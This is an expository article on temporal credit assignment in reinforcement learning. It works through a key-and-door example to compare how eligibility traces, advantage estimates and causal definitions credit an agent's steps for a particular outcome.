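# Temporal credit assignment as an explanation of what an agent's steps caused

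## Credit assignment and the question of what caused an outcome

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment and collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and in many tasks it comes late. A chess program, for example, may be rewarded for winning only when the game ends, after it has made dozens of moves, some good, some bad and some with no effect on the result. To improve, the learning algorithm needs to estimate how much each move contributed to the result, which is called the credit assignment problem. Researchers call it temporal credit assignment when the decisions that might deserve credit follow one another in time.

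Minsky (1961) introduced the problem to the literature in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, where he asked how a machine that has won a game could divide the credit among the many decisions behind the win. He thought that dividing credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only where the decisions are largely independent, and he found the machines that relied on it correspondingly weak. He also discussed Friedberg's program for writing other programs. It generated 64 random instructions, ran them, and after a success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. It learned a few very simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky suspected that the fault lay in how it assigned credit. It rewarded instructions one at a time, but instructions work in groups, so credit for a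 working program belongs to the group.

Every credit assignment algorithm gives each step of an episode a number, the step's credit, and uses it for learning. An engineer who wants to know why a warehouse robot dropped a crate may well look at the same numbers and conclude that the step with the largest one was the cause. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how the numbers were calculated and what the engineer means by a cause.

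### The quantities that training algorithms use

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary for the loop between an agent and its environment. At time step t, the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, and the environment then moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the recorded sequence s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, … is a trajectory. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

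The return is the sum of the rewards from some step to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards in the return, unless γ = 1, in which case the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

Because both the policy and the environment can involve chance, the same state may lead to different returns on different occasions. The value of a state is the average over those occasions, and the action value is the same average when the agent begins with a particular action:

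V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

In both cases the agent follows its policy from then on. If the agent changes what it does later in the episode, the value of what it does now changes too, even if the environment stays the same.

The advantage is the difference between the two:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Since V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take, the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. An action can have a high value but zero advantage if every alternative is just as good.

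The last quantity is the temporal-difference error, which compares two successive predictions:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The exact V is unknown during training, so a learned network, the critic, estimates it. Suppose the critic estimates the expected return at 0.5 before a move and 0.8 after it, with no reward in between and no discounting. Then δ is 0.3, which means the transition went better than expected. This error covers both the agent's choice and the environment's response, so a good move and a lucky response from the environment can produce the same δ.

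### The key-and-door example

The key-to-door task is a familiar test of credit assignment over long delays. The agent has to pick up a key early to open a door much later. A three-step version is small enough to work through by hand.

1. The agent takes a key or leaves it.
2. The agent glances left or right. The glance changes nothing, not even the state.
3. The agent opens door A or door B. With the key, door A wins (reward 1) and door B loses (reward 0). Without the key, a fair coin decides between winning and losing, whichever door the agent opens.

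The policy picks each option with probability 0.5 at every step, and there is no discounting. Such an agent wins half of its episodes.

In one trajectory, the *earned win*, the agent takes the key, glances, opens door A and wins. In another, the *lucky win*, it leaves the key, glances, opens door A and wins. The two differ in one action and end with the same reward, yet most people would explain them differently. They would say that the agent's choices secured the earned win, while the lucky win depended on a coin flip.

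In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a close relative of this task called SkillLuck. The first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a fair coin determines it regardless of the last action. They argue that a correct method should give both the first and the last action more credit after a skilled win than after a lucky one, and should give the last action on the luck branch no credit. Of the methods they compared, only their own met all of these requirements. The requirements are also their own, and are based on the view that credit should track causal effect, whereas much of the field has worked with looser ideas of credit.

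### Credit as the influence of an action

How loose becomes clear from the survey. Pignatelli and colleagues collected half a dozen statements of the problem from recent papers and found that they all paraphrase Minsky. The papers agree on the informal notion and then measure different things. To make the measures comparable, the survey introduces a general form, the assignment function:

K(context, action, outcome) = influence of the action on the outcome

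The outcome, or goal, can be anything one can specify about an episode, such as a high return or a certain final state. The context must include information about the present, such as the current state. It may also include the past, the future or both, with the future given either as a policy the agent will follow or as the recorded rest of the trajectory. The action value and the advantage both fit this form, with the current state as context and the return as outcome. Measures that look back from a known result also fit it.

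This is more a template than a definition, because it doesn't specify which number K should return. But it shows why a question like "how much credit does the key deserve?" can't be answered without specifying the context. One person may be asking about the key at the start of an episode, before a coin-flipping policy has chosen the door. Another may be asking about the key in an episode where the agent is known to have gone on to door A. They may get different numbers for the same action and both be right, because the contexts differ.

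The survey also distinguishes credit from optimality, using a small decision problem. An agent chooses between two actions in each of several states, but only its first choice determines whether it reaches the rewarded square. Any policy that makes the right first choice is therefore optimal. Every later action is also optimal, because no alternative would have done better, but it contributes nothing to the outcome. The same is true of the glance in the key-and-door example, where glancing left and glancing right are both optimal at step 2. On the survey's account, credit should express how *necessary* an action was for the outcome, and a list of optimal actions doesn't show this.

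*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) argues that when every action in a sequence is necessary for the outcome, all of them should receive equal credit. Many algorithms instead give an action less credit the longer ago it happened, using elapsed time as a convenient but unreliable proxy for relevance.

The survey describes credit assignment as estimating influence from experience, and it calls the result an association between action and outcome, even though necessity sounds like a causal notion. The reason is practical. A measure of causal influence would be dependable and would still hold if the data or the goal changed, but causal structure is notoriously hard to discover from associations. Action values are much easier to learn and are enough for choosing good actions. Of the ten measures the survey compares, it marks only two as having any causal character, and it adds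 that one of these, the counterfactual advantage, still falls short as a measure of causal influence.

If the state includes everything the policy reacts to, no hidden factor can influence both the choice of action and the result. The average return after the agent takes an action is then the same as it would be if the agent were forced to take that action. An accurate action-value function Q therefore measures what an action causes on average, in that state and under that policy. Explaining a single win or failure requires a different kind of causal fact.

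### Causes of one particular outcome

Philosophers distinguish type causality, which concerns general claims, from actual causality, which concerns whether an event brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of type causality, while "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year" is a claim of actual causality. Somebody can accept the first claim and still doubt the second. Both examples come from Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

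The simplest criterion for an actual cause is the but-for test, which lawyers also use. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Applying it requires knowing what would have happened without A, and a structural causal model is one way to represent this. Factors outside the model determine its exogenous variables, such as the result of a coin toss, while each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. Replacing a variable's equation with a chosen value is called an intervention. Solving the remaining equations again, with the exogenous variables unchanged, shows what would have happened if the variable had taken that value.

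A reinforcement learning episode fits the scheme without much trouble. Li and colleagues write the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a noise term. The action is likewise a function of the state and a noise term, and so is the reward, with the action as a further input. Once the noise terms are fixed, the whole trajectory follows. In the key-and-door example the only equation of any interest is the one for the result:

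- with the key and door A, result = 1
- with the key and door B, result = 0
- without the key, result = coin (1 or 0, each with probability 0.5)

One can now change the actions of the earned win one at a time, keeping the other two as they were.

| Action in the earned win | Swapped for | Chance of winning after the swap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | Leave the key | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Glance left | Glance right | 1 | 0 |
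| Open door A | Open door B | 0 | 1 |

These drops of 0.5, 0 and 1 are the single-swap answer and the reference point for every technique. Door A passes the but-for test and the glance fails it. Whether the key passes depends on how the coin would have fallen, which the record doesn't show because the agent had the key and never needed the coin. Without the key, the agent would have won if the coin fell well and lost if it fell badly, so the 0.5 is the probability that the key was a but-for cause.

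The drops add up to 1.5, although there was only one win to explain, because the key and door A worked together. Swapping either one removes the benefit of the combination, so part of the win appears in both rows. Getting shares that sum to the total requires a further rule for dividing it, and the best-known rule is Shapley values, from game theory.

Reference points of this kind are harder to find for the lucky win. Suppose the agent had opened door B instead. If a single coin governs both doors, as in the equation above, the coin has already fallen well and the agent still wins. But the game could also have a separate coin behind each door. The record then doesn't show how door B's coin fell, and the swap lowers the chance of winning to 0.5. An agent could play the two versions forever without finding a difference, because every probability in them is the same. *Actual Causality and Responsibility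 Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) makes the general point that a decision process specifies how likely each next state would be after another action, but not which state would have followed on a particular occasion. Several structural models can fit the same process and give different counterfactuals. Whoever explains the episode has to choose one, and the choice can change the verdict on what caused what.

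The but-for test has a weakness even when the model is beyond dispute. In a standard example, which Halpern takes from Paul and Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so the shattering did not depend on her throw, but nearly everyone still wants to say that she broke the bottle.

Halpern's remedy is to run the but-for test while holding some facts of the actual episode in place. On his definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

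1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if one freezes these at the values they actually had and changes the event, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. The event contains no superfluous parts. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause of it.

In the actual episode, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed does not make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. Earlier versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, also allowed one to suppose things that had not happened, such as Billy not throwing. This led to a series of counterexamples.

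The key in the earned win may be in the same position as Suzy's rock. If the coin would have fallen the agent's way, then in a model that contains only the agent's choices, the coin and the result, the key is not a cause of the win. The agent wins without it, and there is no fact we can freeze to make the win depend on the key. But we can add a variable for whether the door opened *by way of the coin*, which it did not in the actual episode. If we freeze that fact and take away the key, the agent loses, so the key is a cause. The two models describe the same episode at different levels of detail. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that every claim that one thing caused another is relative to a particular structural model, and that two closely related models can give opposite answers. Halpern adds that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of actual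 cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

Causal responsibility is the degree to which an event counts as an actual cause of an outcome. Researchers have developed formal measures of this degree and have adapted the definitions to sequences of decisions, where an agent's later choices react to its earlier ones. Moral blame is a separate question, since it depends partly on what the agent knew or believed when it acted.

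### Two questions about the same numbers

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning classify their methods by when the explanation arises. An intrinsic explanation comes from a policy that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Post-hoc methods explain a policy after training, without changing it, even if it is opaque. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they try to explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single choice of action. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, distinguishes only between global explanations of overall behaviour and local explanations of specific decisions. Using credit numbers from training to say why a certain episode succeeded or failed gives a post-hoc explanation of one sequence.

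An explanation of the earned win must identify which action would have to change for the episode to *end* differently. It therefore also differs from the usual counterfactual explanation in this literature, which, as Saulières describes it, identifies which part of the input would have to change for the agent to *act* differently.

Two questions are in play when people discuss credit, and the word covers both:

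- What should the agent do more often?
- What made this episode end as it did?

Training an agent requires estimating which actions it should take more often. This estimate concerns averages over many possible episodes and depends on what the agent is likely to do next. Pignatelli and colleagues remark that picking up a key means little if the policy does not go on to open the door. Explaining why a particular episode ended as it did concerns a single trajectory in which the later actions have already happened. It requires a counterfactual about that trajectory, and hence a structural model. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe work on counterfactual credit assignment as an effort to make agents learn more efficiently, and their own aim as accountability. Li and colleagues want one set of numbers to serve both purposes, and present causal credit as a route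 to agents that are both efficient and explainable.

In easy cases, what the agent should do more often is also what caused the outcome, which is probably why the two questions are so easy to confuse. At the last step of the earned win, the agent should choose door A more often when it holds the key, and choosing door A also made the difference between winning and losing. The answers differ in the lucky win. Without the key, either door leads to a win half the time, so there is nothing for the agent to do more often at the last step. The coin flip made the episode a win, but it isn't one of the agent's actions, so a list of credits for those actions doesn't include it.

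## Eligibility traces: credit by recency

A temporal-difference error arises at one step, but the decision that led to it may lie many steps back. The simplest learning rule, TD(0), corrects only the prediction made just before the error. If an unexpected reward arrives at the end of an episode, TD(0) corrects the last state, and the state before it is corrected only when the agent passes through it again. Eligibility traces speed this up by keeping a fading record of the states the agent has visited. When an error occurs, the algorithm corrects all of those states at once, with larger corrections for more recent ones.

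The idea began with Klopf's 1972 suggestion that a neuron that has just reacted stays eligible to learn for a short while. Richard Sutton's 1984 thesis turned this into the principle that algorithms should credit past actions according to how recently the agent took them. Daley, Machado and White call this the recency heuristic in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) and describe it as a simplifying assumption for an agent that knows nothing yet about its environment.

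### How one error reaches every earlier step

The standard algorithm, TD(λ), stores a number z(s), the trace, for every state s. At each time step it does three things:

1. It multiplies every trace by γλ, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the current state.
3. It changes every value estimate V(s) by αδₜz(s), where δₜ is the current temporal-difference error and α is a small step size.

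To credit actions, the algorithm keeps a trace for each action in each state and adds 1 when the agent takes that action.

In the earned win, the agent takes the key, glances left and opens door A. Suppose the critic's values are exact. The agent picks doors at random, so it wins half the time with or without the key, and the expected return is 0.5 at the start, after the key and after the glance. The expected return doesn't change over the first two steps, so their errors are 0. At the door the agent receives 1 where the critic predicted 0.5, so the error is 0.5. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the traces at the door step are 0.81 for the key, 0.9 for the glance and 1 for the door. Each step's credit is its trace multiplied by 0.5.

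| Action in the earned win | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 0.9 | Credit, λ = 1 | Drop when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Glance left | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Open door A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At λ = 0.9, the useless glance gets more credit than the key. Tuning λ can't put the key ahead, because the key's credit is 0.5λ² and the glance's is 0.5λ. The two are equal only at λ = 0, where the door gets all the credit, and at λ = 1, where every step gets 0.5, which is the return minus the value the critic predicted.

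Adding steps between the key and the door makes the credit less accurate. If the agent glanced ten times between them, the last glance would still get a credit of 0.45, but the key's credit would fall to about 0.16. Swapping the key would still lower the chance of winning by 0.5.

In the lucky win, the agent leaves the key and the coin falls well. The errors are again 0, 0 and 0.5, so the credits are again 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, and leaving the key gets the same credit that taking it got in the other episode. Someone who saw only these numbers couldn't tell the two episodes apart.

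Eligibility traces rely on elapsed time in the way Schubert criticizes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the method's design. Traces assign credit backward from an outcome to the actions before it, which is the right direction for an explanation, but their inventors built them to reproduce a forward-looking calculation. They therefore assign credit based on little besides elapsed time.

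### The forward view and generalized advantage estimation

That other calculation, the forward view, starts from a single step and adds up the errors that will reach it:

credit at step t = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

If the value estimates and the step size stay fixed throughout the episode, this sum gives the same total correction as the backward procedure with its running traces. The backward view is convenient because the algorithm can apply it during the episode, whereas the forward view requires errors that haven't happened yet.

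In the forward view, a higher λ gives less weight to the critic's estimates and more to what happened in the episode. An n-step return is the sum of the next n rewards and the critic's estimate of everything after them. TD(λ) averages these returns over all n, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. For the key in the earned win, the one-step and two-step returns are both 0.5, because they stop before the reward and rely on the critic. All longer returns are 1. At λ = 0.9, the one-step return has weight 0.1, the two-step return has weight 0.09, and the rest have a combined weight of 0.81, so the average is 0.905. Subtracting the predicted 0.5 gives 0.405 again.

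*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses the same decayed sum of errors to train a policy directly. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its sum is positive and less likely if it is negative. TD(λ) uses the sum to correct a value estimate, while generalized advantage estimation uses it as an estimate of the advantage. The arithmetic is identical, so the λ = 0.9 column of the table also holds the generalized advantage estimates for the earned win.

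Schulman and colleagues chose λ by how well agents learned. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, values between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) separates the choice of how far back a credit assignment method passes information about reward from the choice of how it measures an action's influence. λ determines only how far back the information goes.

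### Why the glance does no harm in training

An agent that trains on thousands of episodes will glance left before many losses as well as many wins. A loss gives an error of −0.5 at the door, and the glance gets −0.45. Wins and losses are equally common after a left glance, so its credit averages zero and the agent learns nothing false about glancing. The key's credit also averages zero, because a key is worth nothing to an agent that picks its doors at random. But opening door A *with the key in hand* always wins and gets +0.5, so its credit averages +0.5 and the agent learns its value.

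Schulman and colleagues show why this holds in general. When the critic's values are exact, the errors after a step average zero whatever the agent did at that step, so they carry no information about the action. The decay is meant to cut off the noise they add. On this view, the 0.405 for the key and the 0.45 for the glance are entirely noise.

A real critic is inexact, especially early in training, and the later errors help correct its mistakes. Setting λ to 0 discards those errors, and Schulman and colleagues found that it led to excessive bias and poor performance. They therefore accept some noise in each episode to get a better average. This tradeoff is sensible for a learning algorithm but bad for someone who has a single episode to explain.

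The noise is a problem even in training. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that crediting an action that wasn't essential adds variance, which slows learning. The glance gets +0.45 or −0.45 each time. After 100 episodes with a left glance, its average credit will typically still be off by about 0.045, and reducing that error to 0.0045 takes 10,000 episodes.

Recency can be defended as a rough causal prior, since effects often follow closely on their causes. Daley and colleagues accept that motivation, but their main results give a different justification. They write the credit rule in a general form, with a weight for the error that arrives i steps later, and prove that learning converges to the correct values if the weights are never negative and never increase with i. They then give an example that violates this condition, with two states, no rewards and a version of TD(0) that responds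 to the error one step late. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 40 percent chance of staying in the same state, the estimates drift without limit from the correct value of zero unless they start out equal. Favouring recent steps therefore keeps learning stable, regardless of which steps caused the reward.

The exact shape of the decay matters less. Daley and colleagues also tested weights that stay constant for several steps before dropping. They used a random walk along 19 states and matched the settings so that all versions should learn at the same expected rate. These versions predicted as well as the smooth one when the step size was small and better when it was large. One of them used λ = 0.75 and dropped the weight every three steps. In the earned win, that schedule would give the key and the glance 0.375 each. If an engineer adopted it for faster learning, the glance would lose its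 lead over the key even though the episode was the same.

### Expected and selective traces

Several variants make credit depend on more than elapsed time. van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, replace the trace of the current episode with the average trace over all the ways the agent might have reached its current state:

z(s) = E[eₜ | sₜ = s]

Here eₜ is the ordinary trace at time t. "Expected Eligibility Traces" uses the example of a key and a door. If opening the door leads to an unexpected reward, an ordinary trace credits the path the agent took, including picking up the key. An expected trace also credits other paths that could have led there, such as one where the agent picks up a spare key. The paper proves that, if the state contains all the relevant information, using the expected trace leaves the average update unchanged, with equal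 or lower variance.

In the earned win, this does change the steps' ranking. Suppose the state records only the step number and whether the agent holds the key. Every path that reaches door A with the key includes taking it, but only half include a left glance, so the credit for taking the key stays at 0.405 and the credit for the left glance falls to 0.225. A right glance, which the agent never made, also gets 0.225.

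This is partly an improvement, because the average reflects which earlier steps the agent needed to reach its current state. But it also reflects habit. If the policy glanced left more than 90 percent of the time, the left glance would again get more credit than the key. The lucky win would still get the same numbers as the earned win, so leaving the key would get 0.405. van Hasselt and colleagues call their method counterfactual credit assignment, which can mislead here because the method considers other routes to the *same* state, whereas explaining the win requires knowing what would have followed from a different action. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also objects that expected traces still depend on recency, as ordinary ones do.

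A selective trace weights each state by how much it should matter. In Chelu, Borsa and colleagues' *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022), the algorithm adds a chosen weight ω(s) to the trace where the ordinary rule adds 1, and a weight of 0 leaves the state out. Poorly chosen weights can make learning diverge, so the paper ties the decay to the weight. Under the rule in its video-game experiments, the trace doesn't fade during an ignored step. If the glance is ignored and the decay is 0.9 elsewhere, the earned win gives 0.45 to the key, 0 to the glance and 0.5 to the door. These credits are now in the same order as those in the single-swap answer but differ in size.

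But somebody had to know beforehand that the glance was irrelevant. Chelu and colleagues mostly take the weights as given. In their Ms. Pac-Man experiment, they replaced the agent's view with random noise half the time and told the algorithm which views were noise. Ignoring those views and adjusting the decay brought the score back to its level in the undisturbed game. As future work, they suggest having the algorithm learn that a state is irrelevant when all its actions have the same consequences. The glance fits that description, but an algorithm that could establish this would already have answered the causal question by other means. Pignatelli and colleagues mention a method by Klissarov and colleagues (2022) that learns such weights by adjusting them to improve training. It made credit assignment faster and more accurate in video games and simulated control tasks.

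Nobody seems to have tested any of these variants as an explanation of what an agent's steps caused. van Hasselt and colleagues measured prediction errors and scores in two Atari games, and Chelu and colleagues measured prediction errors, scores and the number of steps an agent needed to reach a goal. *GRPO-λ* (2025), which adapts traces to the training of language models, reports faster learning and an average gain of 3 points on five benchmarks. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) fitted learning rules with and without traces to people's choices, which tests how people learn but not whether the credited steps caused the outcome. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) presents a method that is meant to explain. It keeps a similar record during training, of which events fed into an agent's action values, but it doesn't use an eligibility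 trace, and it aims to show what the agent expects an action to achieve.

### Steps still open to correction

A trace shows only which earlier steps were still eligible for correction when an error arrived, and how strongly the correction would affect each one. This record is exact for a table of values but less exact for a neural network, because the network's trace is a single list of numbers, one for each parameter, that blends the adjustments for all the earlier states. *From Past to Future* (Gupta, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that these stored adjustments can go out of date as the network changes during an episode. A good outcome may then lower the estimated value of an earlier state. Recomputing every adjustment with the current network would fix this, but the computation needed for each update would grow with the length of the episode.

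Where the record is sound, it can help explain the agent's training. If an agent picks up a key 50 steps before the door, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, only about half a percent of the error at the door reaches the step where it picked up the key. This may be why the agent is so slow to learn to fetch keys.

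## Advantage estimates: credit as better or worse than expected

Eligibility traces divide an error among earlier steps mostly by how long ago they happened. An action's advantage is the expected return just after the agent chooses it minus the expected return just before, regardless of elapsed time. In the earned win, the expected return is 0.5 when the agent stands at the doors with the key. It rises to 1 once the agent chooses door A, so that choice has an advantage of 0.5.

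A critic that estimates action values gives the advantage directly. If it estimates only state values, the algorithm uses the temporal-difference error instead, which equals the advantage on average but also includes luck. Training algorithms subtract the state value as a baseline because this makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The subtraction also makes the numbers look easy to interpret, since zero means "as expected" and a negative number means "worse than expected".

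### Mistakes and important states

A critic's prediction can drop suddenly during an episode even when the agent hasn't made a mistake. If the agent leaves the key, opens door A and loses, for example, the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0, although door B would have been no better. A negative advantage is stronger evidence of a mistake because it compares the action with the alternatives in the same state. Opening door B with the key in hand has an advantage of −0.5 and is a mistake.

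Action values can also show which moments deserve attention. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects short clips of an agent's behaviour, so that a person can get to know the agent without watching hours of play. It scores each state by the gap between the best and worst action values, known as state importance:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes the algorithm as running while the agent plays. When a new state has a larger gap than the least important state in the summary, the algorithm replaces that state with the new one and the steps around it. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, instead compares the new state with the most similar one in the summary, which keeps the clips varied.

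Other researchers measure the gap differently. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists a version by Huang and colleagues that subtracts the average action value from the best one. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) subtracts the second-best value, and *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance across actions. For the same three action values of 1, 1 and 0, the gap is 1 by Amir and Amir's formula, a third by Huang's, and 0 if one subtracts the second-best value.

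In the earned win, the state importance is 0 at the key, 0 at the glance and 1 at the door. These values would be the same if the agent had opened door B and lost, because the formula doesn't include the action the agent took. State importance therefore shows where a choice could matter but not whether the agent chose well.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a study by Amir and Amir that used these summaries to show people three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. Participants who watched them judged the agents' relative skill better than those who saw other kinds of summary, but the study didn't test whether people could find the cause of an outcome. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives examples from a small Pac-Man game in which the important states put Pac-Man right next to the food. The gap is large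 there because stepping away means missing the reward, but such a state doesn't explain how the agent found its way to the food. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) points out that the measure can also miss dangerous states. For instance, the gap is zero if every available action leads to a crash.

### The advantage as a causal effect

Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, argue that the advantage is the causal effect of an action on the expected return. They start from the Neyman-Rubin model, in which the effect of a treatment is the difference between its outcome and what would have happened under another treatment. An agent often has more than two actions, so it isn't obvious which alternative to use. Pan and colleagues take up a suggestion by Halpern and Hitchcock and compare the action with what would normally have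 happened. For an agent, that is its policy's average behaviour. The effect of action a on a quantity X in state s is then

E[X | s, a] − E[X | s]

If X is the return, this is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the advantage.

The argument requires that the agent can observe the whole state and that no hidden factor influences both its action and the return. Pan and colleagues expect other settings to need more elaborate methods. They also say they leave counterfactuals aside, so their causal effect belongs to type causality and doesn't identify the actual cause of a particular win. Pignatelli and colleagues reserve the word "causal" for a stricter measure of influence and don't count the advantage as causal.

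The advantage usefully leaves out rewards that the action doesn't affect. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states. In each state the agent goes up for a reward of 1 or down for 0, and both actions lead to the same next state. The action value of going up includes all later rewards, so it changes whenever the agent changes its behaviour further along the chain. The advantage of going up is 1 − π(up | s), which depends only on the policy in the current state. More generally, they prove that an action's advantage depends on later behaviour only until the action stops affecting the expected return. But they note that advantages are less stable in tree-like tasks, where different actions lead to different branches. The key-and-door game is such a task, because taking the key changes what the doors do.

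Their method, Direct Advantage Estimation (DAE), learns advantages without first learning action values. It assigns each action in each state a number Â and requires these numbers to average zero under the policy. Without discounting, it then minimizes

E[(G − Σₜ Â(sₜ, aₜ))²]

Subtracting numbers that average zero can't change the expected return, but it can reduce the variation around it. Pan and colleagues prove that the variation is smallest when Â equals the true advantage for every state and action the policy can reach.

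"Direct Advantage Estimation" compares its method, DAE, with generalized advantage estimation on a chain of 128 states where the true advantages are known. DAE estimated them accurately, while generalized advantage estimation was less accurate because its estimates were so noisy. Agents trained with the noisier method still improved faster at first, but those trained with DAE later overtook them. The true advantages are unknown in the game experiments, so those compared how well agents learned. DAE gave higher average scores over training in all five MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games, and in 32 of 49 full Atari games, while generalized advantage estimation did better in 10 of the 49.

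### Dividing the return into skill and luck

In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) argue that a method should separate the effect of an agent's actions from the effect of chance. If two people buy lottery tickets and one wins, for example, it isn't because the winner chose better numbers. They treat the environment as a second player, called nature, which picks the next state at random, and they calculate nature's advantage the same way as the agent's.

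The result splits the temporal-difference error in two:

δₜ = Adv(sₜ, aₜ) + Bₜ

Bₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The luck term Bₜ is the difference between how things turned out after the action and how they turn out on average. When one adds up the errors over an episode, with discounting, the intermediate values cancel and only the return minus the starting value remains. Therefore

G = V(s₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ [Adv(sₜ, aₜ) + Bₜ]

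The return is the starting value plus skill plus luck. In the 2024 paper, luck affects only the next state. The form above also allows for random rewards and comes from *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026).

An algorithm that learns all three parts from recorded returns could fit the total correctly and still divide it wrongly. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the division is unique under three conditions:

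1. In every state, the advantages average zero under the policy.
2. After every state and action, the luck terms average zero over the possible next states.
3. The training data come from behaviour that has some chance of producing every possible transition, or at least every transition that can occur under the policy in question.

The second condition requires the probabilities of the next states, which the agent usually doesn't know. Pan and Schölkopf therefore train a separate model to approximate them, and any mistake in that model can move credit between skill and luck.

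With exact values, the two wins in the key-and-door game divide as follows.

| | Starting value | First action | Glance | Door A | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned win | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lucky win | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Advantage estimates distinguish the two episodes, which eligibility traces credited identically. In the lucky win, door A has no advantage because door B was just as good, and the coin flip appears as luck. The glance gets no credit in either episode.

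But taking the key also gets no credit in the earned win, because having the key doesn't change the average chance of winning for an agent that picks its doors at random. This is the right answer for deciding whether such an agent should pick up the key at the start of an episode. In the earned win, however, the agent went on to open door A, and given that choice, the key raised the chance of winning from 0.5 to 1. If the agent had opened door B, the key would have lowered the chance from 0.5 to 0. The advantage averages these two effects, and they cancel.

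Taking and leaving the key have the same action value of 0.5, although one leads to a choice that matters and the other to a coin flip. You can't tell from these values that anything cancelled. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* calls this the value ambiguity problem and gives an example from a taxi simulation, where the two best actions led to different but equally good plans that couldn't be told apart by action values alone.

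Separating skill from luck helps agents learn from data that other policies collected. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf trained agents on the five MinAtar games without the advantage or luck term, with only the advantage term, and with both. In Seaquest, which has random events, the average scores were 13.5, 413.5 and 839.4, respectively, when each update covered eight steps. In Breakout, where the transitions aren't random, adding the luck term made no clear difference (9,573 without it and 9,423 with it). In Pan and Schölkopf's 2026 experiments on 47 Atari games, removing the luck term lowered the overall score from 2.79 to 1.75.

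*Skill or Luck?* gives a small example of what goes wrong without the luck term. Half the time, an episode ends at once with no reward. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. The data come from an agent that chooses at random, but the policy being evaluated always takes the reward of 1. The correct starting value is 1/2, but Pan and Schölkopf's formula gives 1/3 without a luck term. This is because the advantage term absorbs the episodes in which the agent chose the reward of 0, which leaves twice as many early endings as wins, with no luck term to correct the imbalance.

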